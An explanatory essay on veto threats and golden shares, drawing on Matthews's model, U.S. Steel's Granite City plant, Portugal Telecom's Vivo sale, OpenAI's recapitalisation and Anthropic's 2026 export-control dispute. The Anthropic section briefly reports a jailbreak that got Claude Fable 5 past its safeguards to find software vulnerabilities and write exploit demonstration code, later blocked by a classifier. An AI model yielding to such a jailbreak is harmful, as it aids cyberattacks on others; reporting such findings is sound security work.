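Firms often don't know how much consenting would cost the veto holder. Suppose the decision is worth 10 to the firm, the holder's cost of consenting is either 0 or 6, and the firm can make one final offer. Only a holder with no cost would accept a tiny offer. Either type would accept an offer of 6, which leaves the firm with 4. If the firm thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the cost is 6, it does better to offer 6. A holder with no cost then collects 6 even though it would never have used its veto.

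### Why a vague threat can work

*Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) works out how much a threat can achieve when it is only words. In its model, the veto holder speaks first. The other side then makes a proposal without knowing what the veto holder wants, and the veto holder accepts or vetoes it. Matthews had American presidents and Congress in mind, and a budget is the simplest example. The numbers below are adapted from a survey of this research, *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004).

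Congress wants to spend $100 million on a programme that now gets nothing. The president has a preferred amount, and dislikes spending above it as much as spending equally far below it. Congress doesn't know the president's preferred amount, only how likely each possible amount is.

| President's preferred spending | Chance | Would sign $100 million? | Would sign $50 million? | Threatens a veto? |
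|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $60 million | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $25 million | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | 20% | No | No | Yes |

If the president stays silent regardless of what he wants, Congress proposes the full 100. That bill has a 50 per cent chance of becoming law, so it is worth 50 on average, while a bill for 50 has an 80 per cent chance and is worth only 40.

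Now suppose the president can speak before Congress proposes a bill. A president who wants 120 has no reason to threaten a veto, since a threat could only reduce the spending. If Congress hears a threat, it can therefore infer that the president is one of the other three types. Against those three, a bill for 100 passes two times in seven and is worth about 29 on average, while a bill for 50 passes five times in seven and is worth about 36, so Congress proposes 50.

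The president who wants 60 is bluffing when he threatens a veto. He would have signed a bill set at 100, but the threat gets him 50, which he prefers. The bluff works because the president who wants 25 makes the same threat and would carry it out. Congress also benefits. Its average result rises from 50 to 55 because the threats lead it to avoid proposing some bills that the president would veto.

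Matthews proved that veto threats of this kind can produce at most two proposals, the proposer's favourite and one compromise. The president can't usefully add that he would accept 50 but not 55, because presidents who would accept much more would say the same thing. By the same logic, a firm should believe a veto holder's precise demand little more than a general warning that the holder may refuse.

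In the model, threats may also have no effect. If Congress ignores everything the president says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and Congress is then right to ignore him. When threats do work, Matthews found, the only proposal ever vetoed is the compromise, because Congress proposes its favourite only to a president who has signalled that he will accept it. In the example, the president who wants no spending vetoes the compromise of 50. So a firm's concession may be refused even though it was the right offer given what the firm knew.

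### Refusing now to be believed later

A veto holder may refuse a deal that it prefers to no deal if refusing could get it better terms next time. Suppose the president who wants 60 threatens a veto, but Congress still proposes 100. If he signs, he ends up 40 away from his goal. If he vetoes and Congress comes back with 50, he is 10 away, but if Congress gives up, he is 60 away. He does better to veto if he thinks the chance of that second bill is above 40 per cent.

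A veto holder has more reason to refuse a firm that will obviously reapply, because the next application may offer more. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) makes the same point about legislation. Congress is likely to try again with an important bill, so the president can veto the first version in the hope of a better one, whereas a veto usually kills a minor bill. In a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron reports that presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20 per cent of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress.

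Reputation can also carry over from one subject to another. Nolan McCarty argued in 1997 that a new president gains the most from seeming hard to please, because he has years of bills ahead of him, and that Congress therefore accommodates him at first to avoid provoking a veto. Consistent with this, Cameron and McCarty report that support for presidents' positions in Congress declined over their terms when the other party was in control, but not when their own party was.

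A government with a permanent golden share and a regulator that reviews dozens of mergers are in a similar position to the new president. If a refusal loses the holder 3 today but gains it 1 more from each later consent, the holder recovers the loss after three more deals. Other firms may also be watching. An investor with a veto over one failing startup has less to gain from a tough reputation, as Georgetown found.

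This works only if the firm is unsure exactly what the holder wants. The political scientist David Primo proved in 2002 that, without such uncertainty, repeating the veto game does not change the outcome, however patient either side is. Patience does help a side get more in Rubinstein's model, because the two sides take turns making offers, whereas in Primo's model only Congress makes them.

### What happened to 106 threatened bills

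Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, measured how often Congress made concessions after a veto threat. They studied 443 of the 2,284 bills of at least moderate importance that Congress sent to presidents from 1945 to 1992. For each bill, they looked for a veto threat. If they found one, they noted the president's objections and checked whether the final bill had moved in his direction.

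Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the 443 bills. Congress met all the president's objections in 10 of these cases, met some in 63, and made no visible concession in 33, a concession rate of 69 per cent. But the sample contained every vetoed bill and only a small fraction of the signed ones, so it heavily overrepresented threats that failed. Applying the weights that Cameron and colleagues calculated to correct for this raises the rate to about 90 per cent.

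That figure is less reliable than it looks, because more than half of its weight comes from 11 ordinary bills that presidents threatened to veto and then signed, each of which represents many bills outside the sample. Concessions counted as "some" can be small. The study also left out bills that never reached the president, including any that Congress abandoned because of a threat.

The study also tested a rival theory, in which a threat works because breaking his word would hurt the president. Ronald Reagan's challenge to supporters of a tax increase, "Go ahead and make my day", was a threat of this kind. If most threats were like that, presidents would rarely sign a threatened bill that met only some of their objections. They did so with 53 per cent of threatened bills, by the weighted estimate. Most threats therefore seem to have been opening positions, closer to what Matthews described.

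Congress rewrites bills constantly, so some of these changes would have happened without a threat. To account for this, Hans Hassell and Samuel Kernell compared threatened and unthreatened riders, 989 in all. Riders are unrelated provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills the government cannot do without. A rider is itself a form of linkage aimed at the president, who must accept it or veto the whole bill. LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) reports that a threat raised the chance that Congress would remove a rider before final passage from 18 to 58 per cent.

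This is the best evidence here that threats themselves change decisions, because it shows what happened to similar provisions that nobody threatened. But presidents chose which riders to threaten and may have picked ones with weak support, a bias that statistical controls can only partly correct. The threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives but made filibusters and deadlock more likely in the Senate, so they probably worked partly because the president's allies learned from them what to obstruct.

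### How far a firm is like a legislature

A firm that needs consent resembles Congress in the ways that matter most to Matthews's model. It drafts the proposal, it is unsure what the veto holder will accept, and a refusal leaves things as they were. Several differences suggest that threats should work better on firms than on Congress.

Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers, and about 45 per cent of its override attempts between 1945 and 1992 succeeded, but a company has no way to outvote a golden share. In 18 of the 33 cases where a threat brought no visible concession, Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of overriding it, so it may have seen little need to give way. Congress also sometimes wants a veto because it can make the president look extreme before an election, and five more of the 33 cases fit that pattern. Companies seldom gain anything from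 a public refusal. They can also offer the holder of a golden share many things unrelated to the plan, which makes it easier to settle.

Other differences favour the firm. Congress can't choose another president, but a company may be able to build in another country, sue, or find a plan that needs nobody's consent. A president's views on taxes or foreign aid are also fairly public, whereas an investor may never have told the company what it thinks of a merger. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a very poor guide to how often companies give way. The finding that threats can change proposals, even when the holder may not mean them, applies better to companies.

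### Delay as a refusal that nobody records

A veto holder can also stop a plan by not answering. American law gives the president little room to do this, because a bill normally becomes law if he does nothing for ten days. But if Congress is about to adjourn when a bill reaches him, he can block it by ignoring it. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress has no chance to override it.

Many consent rights have no deadline, so a company may at any time face something like a pocket veto, where the holder blocks a decision by not answering. Suppose a merger is worth 10 to the firm but loses 1 for every month of waiting. After eight months it is worth 2, which only just covers the holder's cost of consenting, so the firm gives up. The file then contains a withdrawn application but no refusal.

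Delay is useful to the holder because it doesn't have to give reasons, a court has no decision to review, and the holder can still say yes if the firm improves its offer. The holder can also blame its workload, often truthfully.

Quick approval after a firm makes a concession suggests that the agency was waiting for the concession. FCC staff approved the Verizon and Charter deals almost as soon as they received each company's letter on diversity programmes. An agency that can finish within a day of receiving a promise was probably not still studying the effect on broadband prices. The timing is imperfect evidence, because a firm may hold back its concession until it hears that the review is nearly finished.

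### Plans that managers drop in advance

A firm can also give way before the veto holder has said anything. Suppose closing a plant would save a company 10, but announcing the closure would cost it 3 because customers would look for other suppliers and the best workers would leave. If the board thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the government will block the closure, the expected saving is 2, which is less than the cost of the announcement. The board therefore drops the plan, and the government may never learn that it existed.

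Cameron calls the effects of an expected veto "anticipation effects" and suspects that they matter more than actual vetoes. In the simplest model that Cameron and McCarty describe, everyone knows what everyone else wants, so Congress never passes a bill that the president would successfully veto. The veto changes policy although the president never uses it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer a veto's power from how often its holder uses it. A golden share that a government has held for twenty years without refusing anything may have had no effect, or may have kept every unwelcome plan off the agenda.

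Managers can also give up more than they need to. In the budget example, Congress offers 50 to a president who would have signed 100. A board that has never tested its government's limits will make the same mistake, and the government gains something it might not have bothered to ask for. If a manager drops the plan without telling anyone, no negotiation could correct the error.

The threat of a veto isn't necessarily harmful. If a defence company never considers selling a sensitive subsidiary to a hostile state, the veto is working as its designers intended and takes almost no effort to enforce. Harm is more likely when managers act on guesses about wishes unrelated to the veto's purpose, for instance by avoiding a supplier they think a minister dislikes.

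### A phone call about Granite City

U.S. Steel idled one blast furnace at its Granite City plant in southern Illinois in 2019 and the other in 2023. After that, the plant made no steel of its own and only rolled slabs into sheet. In early September 2025 the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that the rolling would stop in November. It planned to concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana, and said it would not lay off the Granite City workers or cut their pay.

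Three months earlier, the government had obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving its $14.1 billion sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, sets out the terms. The share carries no claim on profits and has no end date. It lets the government veto:

- the closure or idling of existing plants;
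- the transfer of jobs to other countries;
- a move of the headquarters;
- cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest;
- purchases of competing businesses.

It also lets the government appoint one independent director, which is an affirmative right.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned that U.S. Steel planned to stop supplying slabs to its Granite City plant, he called the company's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow operations to cease and that President Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). Within days, U.S. Steel reversed its decision and said it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely".

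Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel*. According to the Harvard Law Review, the administration exercised its right to veto the closure. The White House's version fits the reported events better, since a telephone call seems to have been enough and neither news report mentions a formal refusal. The law review also says the workers would soon be out of work, which contradicts what U.S. Steel had told them. The company said only that it had "found a solution", and declined to discuss the White House's claim.

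The threat was easy to believe. Keeping the plant open would cost the government nothing as a shareholder and would please voters in a steel town. This was also the first known test of the new share, so if the government had backed down, every other company under a similar arrangement would have learned that it could ignore the government.

Giving way probably also cost U.S. Steel little. It had intended to keep paying the workers, so closing the line would have saved only the other costs of running it. The Associated Press reports that the protections for Granite City expire in 2027, compared with 2035 for the company's other plants, so the company could comply for about two years and then reconsider. Nippon will also need Washington's approval for many future decisions. A closure worth far more to the company would have been a harder test of the veto threat.

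Here the government used the share directly, without linkage. To keep a plant running, it threatened to veto the plant's idling, and there is no sign that it asked for anything unrelated. The Harvard Law Review sees an advantage in such shares because they create a continuing conversation in which a company can argue for a particular plan. That is true, but the same conversation gives an official the chance to mention something else he wants.

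### Portugal Telecom and the sale of Vivo

In 2010 a veto may have raised the price of a deal even though a court had ruled against the veto. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, wanted to buy Portugal Telecom's half of the company that controlled Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator. It raised its offer from €5.7 billion to €6.5 billion and then, just before Portugal Telecom's shareholders met on 30 June, to €7.15 billion. Shareholders with 73.9 per cent of the votes cast accepted the offer, but the Portuguese government used its special shares to block the sale.

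On 8 July the European Court of Justice ruled that those shares broke EU law. Telefónica let its offer lapse in mid-July, but the two companies kept talking. On 28 July they agreed on €7.5 billion, Portugal Telecom announced that it would buy a little over a fifth of Oi, another Brazilian operator, and this time the government did not object.

Most of the increase in Telefónica's offer came before the veto. Telefónica had already added €1.45 billion because Portugal Telecom's board had resisted and it still had to win over shareholders. The final price, agreed after the veto, was €350 million higher than the one shareholders had accepted, an increase of about 5 per cent. Fear of the government may have contributed to the earlier increases, but there is no way to know by how much.

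The earlier increases don't explain the last one, however. Shareholders had accepted €7.15 billion, and without the veto Telefónica would presumably have paid only that. The likeliest explanation for the extra it paid after the ruling is that it wanted to combine Vivo with its own Brazilian business quickly. The judgment did not immediately remove the special shares from the company's rules, and a determined government could have delayed the deal further. A buyer in a hurry has a lower bargaining weight, so on this reading Telefónica paid more once the veto had reopened a finished negotiation.

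The extra €350 million also went to Portugal Telecom, not to the state. The government had wanted the company to stay in Brazil, so the Oi stake is the more interesting concession. It is also harder to attribute to the veto. Portugal Telecom's managers wanted to stay in Brazil too, and the sale gave them the money, so they might well have bought into Oi anyway. The investment turned out badly, and Oi sought protection from its creditors in 2016. If the veto did push the company towards Oi, its shareholders probably lost more on that investment than they gained from the higher sale price.

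### Counting threats that leave no trace

Suppose that companies subject to one government's veto come up with 100 plans that the government would dislike or want to study. Managers drop 60 of them without asking. They change another 25 after an official speaks to them privately, and the government then approves those. It approves 10 more unchanged and refuses 5. The veto has stopped or altered 90 of the 100 plans, but the official record shows only 40 applications and 35 approvals, so the government appears lenient and its veto appears to matter little.

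These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to collect, because a minister's telephone call to a chief executive leaves much less evidence than a written threat. Even in Washington, where presidents issue many threats in writing, researchers overlooked a large part of the evidence for years. The White House has long sent Congress official notes on pending bills, called Statements of Administration Policy. *Introduction to SAPs* counts 195 of them with veto threats in the Congress of 1991–92, and notes that political scientists had mostly been unaware of these documents and relied on newspapers and speeches. Cameron and colleagues also searched newspapers, presidential papers and a congressional almanac, so they may have classed some threatened bills as unthreatened.

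The known cases became public for unusual reasons. The public heard about Granite City partly because the White House was proud of what it had done. The Vivo case became known because Vivo was a listed company's largest asset and its sale needed a shareholder vote. Basho's story came out because a judge could read the investor's emails. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but their number doesn't indicate how common it is.

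Successful threats are mostly invisible, which makes vetoes look weaker than they are. Vetoes can also look stronger than they are, because officials like to take credit for decisions that companies would have made anyway, and companies like to blame the government for plans they abandoned for commercial reasons.

The effect of a veto threat is hard to isolate for American presidents because, as Cameron points out, every one has had the veto, which leaves no one to compare them with. Golden shares are more promising, since governments have created some and given up others. If a veto has been holding back a certain kind of plan, more such plans should appear once it is gone. Something like this happened in Britain, where the regional electricity companies drew a burst of bids after the government redeemed its golden shares in them. But governments also tend to give up a veto when they no longer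 mind what it was preventing, so the bids may reflect the government's change of attitude as much as the loss of the veto.

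## What AI developers have conceded to parties whose consent they needed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made concessions to parties whose consent they needed, and many of the terms are public. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not change its corporate structure unless Microsoft, a major investor, agreed and the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before it could give foreigners access to its two newest models. Microsoft relied on its contracts and its investment, the attorneys general on charity law, and the Commerce Department on export law. None of them held a golden share.

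### Why OpenAI could not restructure alone

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In October 2025 it completed a plan, known as the recapitalisation, that kept the nonprofit in control and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit.

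Without consent, OpenAI would have kept its old structure and could have kept selling its products, but it would have found it harder to raise money. Completing the change opened the way to new funding and a possible stock-market listing in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The Japanese investor SoftBank had announced in spring 2025 that it could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Missing that deadline would probably have cost OpenAI well under $20 billion, since it would have kept the shares it did not sell and might have found another buyer for them.

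### What Microsoft received and gave up

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the recapitalisation. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the new company afterwards, a stake worth about $135 billion. Its stake was 32.5 per cent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the fall reflects investment by others rather than a concession by Microsoft.

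Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their commercial contracts at the same time. Under the older terms, which Microsoft (2025) had described in January, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue ran through 2030.

| Subject | Before | October 2025 terms | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Microsoft |
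| Deciding that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | Microsoft |
| Developing AGI without OpenAI | Microsoft restricted | Microsoft free to do so | Microsoft |
| Computing | Microsoft had first refusal on supplying it | No first refusal, but OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services | Both |
| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Within Microsoft's rights | Outside them | OpenAI |
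| Releasing models for anyone to download | OpenAI restricted | Allowed for models that meet capability criteria | OpenAI |
| Serving US national-security customers | Tied to Azure | Any cloud | OpenAI |

The change to the AGI clause may matter more than it looks, because some of Microsoft's rights end when AGI arrives. OpenAI could previously affect those rights by announcing that it had reached AGI, but now it has to convince a panel.

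Fortune (2025) called Microsoft's loss of cloud exclusivity a concession, but it was a limited one. Except for national-security customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API must still go through Azure until AGI is achieved. Microsoft gave up the first chance to supply OpenAI's own computing and received a very large order.

The $250 billion is also a poor measure of what OpenAI conceded, because OpenAI needs a lot of computing and would have bought much of it anyway. The cost of the promise, k in the bargaining model, is only what OpenAI pays above the price of its best alternative, plus the loss of flexibility. If Azure were 2 per cent more expensive than that alternative, OpenAI would pay about $5 billion extra.

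Exchanging Microsoft's old interest for new shares was part of the recapitalisation itself, but the cloud order and the longer rights to models were not, so they fit the definition of linkage. This linkage could have helped both companies, because OpenAI wanted freedom to use other suppliers, Microsoft wanted rights that would last beyond 2030, and each could give up something the other valued more. They might well have made some of these trades without a restructuring.

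Microsoft also had reason to settle. It could have fallen back comfortably on its old contract, but as a large shareholder it would have borne much of the damage if the recapitalisation had failed. In the earlier merger example, a 32.5 per cent profit stake lowers the price a holder charges for its consent from 6 to about 4.1. Nobody outside the two companies can calculate what Microsoft actually charged, because the published terms do not separate payment for consent from ordinary trade.

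### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened her review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and took more than a year. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, even if incorporated elsewhere.

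Neither attorney general had a veto as simple as an investor's, because one who objected would probably have had to persuade a court. The limits of Bonta's authority were also in dispute. In a May letter to him, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying with the law and noted that its critics had raised arguments about the scope of his office's powers. But a lawsuit could have lasted well past SoftBank's deadline, so even an attorney general who might have lost in court had leverage.

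After Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI, it dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. This was its largest concession, and it came before the written commitments of October. Jennings described the commitments made to her as a condition of her decision not to object, and OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Commitment | Delaware | California | Connection with charity law |
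|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Yes | Yes | Strong: the charity keeps control of the business |
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Strong: the charity's purpose survives |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Yes | Yes | Strong, given what the mission is |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release | Yes | Yes | Strong, for the same reason |
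| The nonprofit can use the company's models, research and staff | Yes | Yes | Strong: the charity benefits from its assets |
| OpenAI continues measures to reduce risks to teenagers | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Both headquarters are in California | No | Yes | Weak |

Donors and the state allowed OpenAI to exist as a charity for a particular purpose, the safe development of AGI. A restructuring that let shareholders override safety would have damaged that purpose. The safety commitments, including the rule about halting AI models, help prevent that damage, so they are cures. An attorney general could not use charity law to demand the same rule from Google, which was not set up as a charity.

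The safety commitments also created a new veto. Under the California agreement, the company had to sign a contract giving the nonprofit's safety committee an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security. The committee can stop a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

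The special shares held by OpenAI's nonprofit, called Class N, are a little like a golden share. While the nonprofit holds them, the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. Unlike the usual golden share, they are not held by a state, and they carry an affirmative right to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit also has a profit stake of about 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

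All of this depends on whether the nonprofit's directors are willing to resist the company. Jennings required at least two of them, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board after the first year. The others may sit on both boards, so they could be supervising their own decisions. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the nonprofit's independence and got no reply.

Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group put most weight on the rule that directors must place the mission above shareholders' interests in decisions about safety.

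### The promise to stay in California

The promise about headquarters is the clearest sign of an official using charity law to get something outside its purpose. Two weeks before the deal closed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly assured Bonta that the company would stay and grow in the state. Asianet Newsable reports that this was one of the assurances that helped win approval. The opening paragraphs of the agreement mention jobs, office space, and state and local tax revenue, none of which charity law exists to protect.

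California can supervise a charity more easily when its offices, records and directors are nearby, and a move might be a first step towards taking charitable assets out of the state's reach. These concerns would justify asking for notice of a move, but they are a weak reason to dictate where the for-profit company has its headquarters. According to the agreement, California law already covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained no promise about location.

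OpenAI probably gave up very little by promising to stay in the state. The promise is subject to the directors' duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission, so the boards could argue for leaving if circumstances changed. The nonprofit also agreed to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to review the move and object, but not a veto. OpenAI pays the reasonable costs of the review.

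The same notice rule covers a change of control, a change of mission and any loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. Bonta's office therefore exchanged a single decision for a continuing role. The terms are fairly clear. Either side can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, and the document rules out any other understandings, "oral or otherwise", on the same subject.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

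On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

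Anthropic was still allowed to serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and only about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). So it switched both models off for everyone. If it could have checked nationality, it would have kept its American customers while it negotiated, which would have given it a much better fallback.

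Anthropic has not published how much the shutdown cost. Its older models stayed available, so it still had revenue, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* pointed out that customers of a frozen model go elsewhere and the gap widens daily. Anthropic had also finished paying for the models' development and could not recover that money by cancelling the project, a position that makes a firm vulnerable to hold-up.

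One stated reason for the export controls was a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials said the problem went beyond the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the government's request for a fix seriously enough, and that this had damaged trust. Sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic the release was the first test of a new executive order on AI.

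A source close to Anthropic denied this, and said that in the first call officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down but gave no details. Anthropic also disputed the danger, reporting that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, but Fox Business reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is specific and fairly persuasive on this jailbreak, but it does not rule out worse ones, and the government may have had evidence that it did not release.

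The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to give the department this power was still before Congress. A customer of Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the controls. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) described them as a significant new application of export law.

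A doubtful legal basis did not help Anthropic much, because a final ruling usually takes months. Similarly, Portugal's veto over the sale of Vivo may have raised the price even after a court had ruled against the veto.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The government relented in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models.

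Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would find and fix security risks without waiting to be asked, help officials set standards for the models it releases now and later, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account, published the same day, has much more detail. The company said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and that this stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also made four broader promises:

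- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publication;
- to set up teams for joint research and give the government a "significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for testing and research;
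- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The new classifier is plainly a cure, since it fixes the fault that prompted the order, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Reporting malicious activity is also close to the purpose of the controls.

The other promises go beyond the jailbreak of Fable 5. Early access covers models that did not yet exist, and computing power for joint research would be useful to the government even if nobody had jailbroken Fable 5. These promises are closer to policy conditions, although they do concern AI security. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's post mentions jobs, plant locations or diversity programmes.

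It is also unclear how much of this the licence requirement produced. Anthropic described its promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and had already collaborated with the government on testing for almost two years. It also called for similar rules to bind every frontier developer. A company that supports testing may give up little by offering it, and is happy for competitors to face the same burden. The fast-tracked classifier and the computing allocation are more likely to be concessions that the shutdown extracted, but Anthropic might have offered them in some form anyway.

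According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the outcome than the promises about future models. Officials may also have given way for other reasons. The Next Web reported that several outlets credited industry criticism and the fear of helping foreign rivals.

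### What remains undisclosed

Nobody has published the terms of the commitments in Lutnick's letter, so outsiders do not know how early Anthropic must give the government a model, how much computing power it must provide, or what would count as a breach. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

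The arrangement is therefore less settled than OpenAI's with California. The Commerce Department can still withdraw its consent. Because Anthropic has to guess what would provoke a withdrawal, it will probably be careful about more than the three listed promises.

Some later events fit this expectation. In September, Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." At an international meeting that week, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown praised a social-media post by President Trump in favour of data centres and highlighted the company's support for the administration's pledge on electricity bills. Lutnick had addressed his letter of 30 June to Brown rather than to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with whom the administration had clashed.

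Public praise of this kind may be political compliance, but it is weaker evidence of a concession than Paramount's $16 million settlement with Trump, which was itself circumstantial evidence. AI companies need data centres, so they have their own reasons to applaud a president who supports them, and there is no evidence that Lutnick asked for the praise.

The episode may also have influenced other developers. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers after a government request. According to Mayer Brown, a developer announced a similar limited release on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and called it a short-term step. The executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But a company that had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline had good reason to agree to a voluntary request, though it may also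 have shared the government's concern.

### The Pentagon asks for any lawful use

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is a useful comparison because the government had no corporate veto to trade for the change it wanted in how it could use Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order saying that the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

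In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The decision also affected contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so Anthropic could lose more than its own sales to the military.

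The government saw Anthropic as the party with the veto. If a supplier can forbid particular uses of a tool that the armed forces depend on, it has some control over operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that the military "needs full access" to models in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This is a reasonable argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for calling a company a security risk because it refused a contract term.

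Anthropic argued that the designation was unlawful retaliation. It challenged two designations, made under different laws, in different courts. So far it has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on its free-speech, due-process and administrative-law claims and permanently blocked one designation. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier by lawful means.

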